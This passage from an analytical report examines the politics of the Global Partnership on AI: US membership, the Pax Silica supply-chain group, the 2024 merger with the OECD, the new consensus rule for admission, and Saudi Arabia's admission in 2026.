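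The United States refused to join GPAI and then joined under Trump, stayed under Biden and has so far stayed under Trump again. Its membership has not changed with the party in power, unlike its membership of the Paris climate agreement, which Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Party has made more difference to what each administration wanted from international work on AI. Biden's officials helped to write a code of conduct and build a network of safety institutes, while Trump's have attacked international rules and promoted exports.

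### Pax Silica

The second Trump administration has put its diplomatic effort into Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the group's declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. All seven are GPAI members. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, and the EU, Canada, Taiwan and the OECD as guests.

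Pax Silica grew quickly. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said it had 24 member countries, as reported in The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The EU, previously a guest, signed that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories. Another text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35. In November ten of the partners, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places it in the context of competition with China.

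The grouping's partners sign a declaration about supply chains and economic security, without GPAI's test of shared values and responsible conduct. Helberg said it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", which leaves room to judge who is useful and who is trustworthy. The Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, can meet that standard without any discussion of democratic values.

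Pax Silica also offers its members material help, whereas GPAI offers reports and tools. Helberg cited a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, an industrial zone in the Philippines and a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University. In this it resembles WAICO, China's organisation, which also attracts members with practical help.

Pax Silica and GPAI do not compete directly, and most of Pax Silica's original signatories have belonged to GPAI since its launch. But Pax Silica weakens the case Kratsios made for GPAI in 2020, that the United States needed to stand with other democracies against China's use of AI. The United States now has a way to organise countries against dependence on China without requiring them to be democracies or to agree on how governments should use AI.

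## How did these politics shape the merger with the OECD and the wider membership?

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 mainly because its members could not agree on a new arrangement for the secretariat and wanted to cut costs and duplicated work. There is much less evidence that rivalry with China or pressure from Washington caused the merger. The merger brought in sixteen countries, most of them rich, that had never applied, and it gave every member a veto over newcomers. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in February 2026 after no member vetoed it.

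### The failed hosting talks

GPAI's secretariat was at the OECD under a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that ran until December 2023. Members negotiated that year but failed to agree on a replacement, according to a concept note the secretariat prepared for them in June 2024. They then extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. The note gives no reason for the failure and does not name the governments that disagreed.

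Brookings does not discuss these talks, but its account of GPAI's early years suggests that the difficulty was settling who would pay and who would be in charge. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and used the OECD for legal and administrative convenience. Other members felt that the two founders were in control. To attract members, the founders had also let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. This made the budget unpredictable, and staff kept leaving.

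The talks had already failed when ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023. Even so, they promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". In the same paragraph, they backed closer work with the OECD and UN bodies to avoid duplication. They also welcomed a proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future.

Eighteen members joined the group, which met five times between January and May 2024. It proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. On 7 March the executive council chose the joint body, with less than four months left in the hosting arrangement. Whatever members thought of independence, the deadline made the OECD option easier. A secretariat elsewhere would have needed a host, staff and money, and governments that had just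 failed to renew an existing arrangement would have had to agree on all three.

The last steps were rushed. On 4 June the executive council approved the plan on condition that it clarify the role of the expert centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo. One member then asked for more detail on equal treatment and control of the budget. The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval.

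The note does not name the member that asked for the extra detail. The six members outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) had the most to gain from equal treatment. India is the most likely, because it chaired GPAI that year and the declaration from the meeting it hosted a week later repeats the promise of equality in three paragraphs. This is a guess, and Singapore or Brazil would have had the same interest.

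### What India gave up and gained

India wanted GPAI to do more for developing countries. At the December 2023 summit, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, said the benefits of AI should reach every country, including those in the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). Ministers supported India's plan for wider access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, and made sustainable agriculture a new priority. They promised to recruit new members with "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". Members also gave Senegal a seat on the steering committee, according to Jain's *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (2023).

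Seven months later, in a second New Delhi declaration, the ministers of GPAI (2024) recalled their commitment to an independent identity and announced the merger. GPAI kept little of that independence. Its publications had carried a notice that GPAI was separate from the OECD, but they would now carry both logos and appear on a website hosted by the OECD. OECD rules would govern GPAI's meetings and finances.

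In return, India and the other five non-OECD members got equal footing. The concept note defines this as no distinction between members "in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. This includes jobs in the secretariat, for which the OECD was arranging to make citizens of the six countries eligible. Officials from all members meet at least twice a year in the new plenary, which approves policy reports and frameworks as well as practical projects. India therefore gained an equal say in work that had belonged to the OECD, and it co-chaired the plenary with Slovakia for the rest of 2024.

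Equal footing has limits. GPAI approves its own budget, but that budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. The OECD's council also controls the text of the AI Principles, so India can help decide how GPAI applies them but can't vote on changes to them.

Canada and France gave up more than the other OECD countries. Their centres were once in charge of most of the substantive work. They are now observers in the plenary, and each has one seat on a steering group that prepares decisions but cannot make them. The centres can still run their own projects under a related brand, but without money from GPAI's budget.

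### Why the members merged

The concept note gives "reducing costs and duplication" as an aim of the merger, and the figures support this. Each member's contribution to the old secretariat was EUR 54,000 a year, which would have totalled about EUR 1.6 million if all 29 members had paid. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year. The comparison is rough because Canada, France and Japan paid for the expert centres separately, but GPAI's secretariat was clearly small and had to coordinate with a larger OECD team on the same subject. Official papers tend to give uncontroversial reasons, but the concept note is more credible because it also records an embarrassing failure to agree.

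The United States' role is harder to judge. American officials had complained about duplication since before their country joined, and the merger addressed that complaint. In mid-2024 the United States sat on both GPAI's steering committee and the bureau of the OECD's working party on AI, so it was well placed to press for a merger, but there is no sign that it did, or that it threatened to leave. Even if the merger later helped GPAI escape the American withdrawals of January 2026, members could hardly have planned for that in the spring of 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

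The evidence that rivalry with China shaped the merger is weaker still. Neither the concept note nor the July declaration mentions China, and Beijing proposed its own organisation a year after the merger. Xi Jinping had complained about "exclusive groups" in October 2023, so members had some reason to want GPAI to look more open. Brookings argued afterwards that the merged body was diverse enough to escape criticism that it was not inclusive. The merger could therefore serve as an answer to China, but Brookings's argument does not show that members intended it as one.

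The partnership's aim of reaching developing countries probably influenced the terms of the merger, such as equal footing and lower fees, more than the decision to merge. Inclusive participation was one of four priorities that the executive council set in March 2024, and the OECD (2024) said in its announcement of the merger that the partnership hoped to welcome "developing and emerging economies". But that aim does not explain why the partnership merged with an organisation whose members are mostly rich countries.

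### The new rules for joining

New members now need the consensus of all existing members, so any one member can block a country from joining. Under the old two-thirds rule, blocking a country took ten of the 29 members, and it would have taken sixteen in a partnership of 46 countries and the EU.

The United States can therefore block China's admission on its own, as can India, Japan or any other member country. Each new member gains the same veto over later applicants, as Saudi Arabia did in February 2026, so every enlargement makes the next one a little harder.

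The formal commitment is stricter too. A government could once endorse a copy of the OECD AI Principles in its letter of application, but now it must adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself. Adherence is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to implement the Recommendation. An OECD report (2024) lists eight non-member adherents as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among them, but they had joined GPAI by the easier route and the merger let them stay on that basis. China had not adhered either, and its endorsement of the similar G20 principles would no longer be enough to join.

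Applicants must also play an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and be able to nominate qualified experts. The OECD's published conditions do not include the democracy ratings that a GPAI subcommittee suggested in 2021.

Countries outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year for membership, 63 per cent less than the old contribution. OECD members pay through the organisation's core budget. The saving might matter to a small, poor government, though finding officials and experts to take part probably costs more than the fee.

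It is less clear what happens when a member stops meeting the conditions. Countries must "meet and sustain" them, but the concept note has no procedure for expulsion. The old rules allowed ministers to remove a member by a two-thirds vote. If the ordinary consensus rule applied, a member would have to agree to its own removal. The OECD's rules of procedure, which also govern the partnership, might offer another way to remove a member, but a government that wanted to act against one would first have to establish what that way was.

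### How GPAI grew to 46 countries

GPAI started with 14 countries and had 28 by 2022, not counting the EU. The merger added the 16 OECD countries that had not joined, bringing the total to 44. Of those 16, 13 were European and the others were Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the total to 46 in February 2026, and the OECD lists no country that joined later. Half of the 32 countries added since the launch joined through the merger, without applying.

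GPAI did not assess the conduct of those sixteen. One was Hungary, which the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) classifies as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it held multiparty elections that were not free and fair. The report puts India, Serbia and Türkiye in the same category. All three were members before the merger, so by V-Dem's standard GPAI already included countries that were not democracies before the merger and Saudi Arabia's entry.

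The merger also tilted GPAI's membership further towards rich countries. Six of its 28 countries (21 per cent) were outside the OECD before the merger, and the same six made up 14 per cent of the 44 countries afterwards. The two countries that joined later raised the share to 17 per cent, but both have high incomes. Ministers had promised in December 2023 to concentrate on low and middle-income countries, but none has joined by application since then.

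China's organisation, by contrast, signed up many developing countries within months. One reason may be that a poor country gains little from joining GPAI. GPAI publishes its reports and tools for anyone to use, and it is developing an AI policy toolkit with countries outside its membership. Members can influence this work, but they do not get the training places that China offers. Joining also takes longer than signing a founding agreement, because an applicant must adhere to the Recommendation, complete a form and wait for every member to agree.

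Malta was an easy case because it belongs to the EU and had adhered to the OECD Recommendation by 2023. In *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, Malta's economy ministry (2026) connected GPAI's work with human rights and democratic values, and the minister spoke of access to expertise and benefits for start-ups.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no elected national officials. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* scores it 9 out of 100, with 1 of 40 points for political rights and 8 of 60 for civil liberties. The V-Dem Institute classes it as a closed autocracy, the lowest of its four categories, and it is the first country in that category to join GPAI. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) rates every state in the Middle East and North Africa except Israel as authoritarian or hybrid, its two lowest categories. These are the three general indices that GPAI's subcommittee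 listed in 2021.

Saudi Arabia met the formal condition in June 2025 by adhering to the OECD Recommendation, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). It could also point to a data protection law, guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, and a UNESCO-backed centre for AI ethics in Riyadh. Saudi officials often mention that it ranks third in contributions to the OECD's policy observatory, with more than 60 policies. The ranking is based on the number of policies each government reports, so it shows effort and an interest in the OECD's approval, but not whether the policies protect anyone.

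Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, announced the country's entry at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026), the state news agency added that membership would let the kingdom shape international AI standards and make it more attractive to foreign investors. The last reason is perhaps the most revealing, because membership can reassure investors only if they believe GPAI is selective.

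GPAI had its own reasons to want Saudi Arabia as a member. The country is its first Arab member, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026), and GPAI's co-chairs wrote that a wider membership would bring in more regional perspectives.

The human rights condition is the hardest to reconcile with Saudi Arabia's admission. Freedom House says the Saudi government relies partly on "pervasive surveillance" to stay in power. Eighteen days before GPAI's council met, the Saudi rights group ALQST (2026) reported that most of the political prisoners released in 2025 still faced heavy restrictions, and that the authorities were using the death penalty more. ALQST was not writing about GPAI, and public criticism of the admission is hard to find. Members receive each application form as submitted, but the co-chairs did not explain how members had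 judged the Saudi one.

Saudi Arabia's admission required consensus, which means no member objected, including the United States and the Nordic democracies. Some may have had doubts but stayed silent. Blocking Saudi Arabia would have started a quarrel with a rich and well-connected state over a seat in a non-binding partnership.

The decision also weakens the argument that China is absent because of its low democracy rating. Saudi Arabia has the same Freedom House score and V-Dem category as China, so a low rating cannot by itself disqualify a country. Saudi Arabia adhered to the OECD Recommendation and applied, and there is no public record that China has done either. If China applied, it would face a veto from the United States, which treats China as its main rival in AI and Saudi Arabia as a partner.

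### Democratic language after the merger

GPAI kept some of its democratic language as it grew. In December 2023, ministers described their values as "rooted in democratic values and human rights". The July 2024 declaration that announced the merger mentions democratic values only in a list of things that AI puts at risk. However, ministers also reaffirmed the OECD Recommendation, which contains the phrase "democratic values", and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which China had also adopted.

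Democratic language returned five months later, at a meeting hosted by Serbia, which V-Dem lists as an electoral autocracy. In the Belgrade declaration of 4 December 2024, GPAI's ministers began by reaffirming their commitment to individual liberty, "values of democracy", the rule of law and human rights (GPAI 2024). This wording is stronger than anything in the two New Delhi declarations. It also resembles the OECD's description of its own purpose, which includes preserving individual liberty, so the merger may have strengthened GPAI's democratic vocabulary.

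Members disagreed in Belgrade about citing UNESCO's recommendation again, and left it out of the declaration (GPAI, 2025). Several delegations wanted a more inclusive and diverse membership, and members wrote in the declaration that they looked forward to developing and emerging economies joining. The Serbian government's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted* reports that all 44 countries and the EU eventually approved the text. Members evidently saw no conflict at that point between democratic language and a wider membership.

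The February 2026 statement, which welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, refers twice to "shared values" or a "values-based approach" and mentions neither democracy nor human rights. Praising democracy while welcoming Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, may have been awkward. But the statement is only a co-chairs' summary and is mostly about projects. The co-chairs also named the Belgrade declaration as a guide to GPAI's work, so Saudi Arabia joined a partnership still working from a text that begins with individual liberty and democracy.
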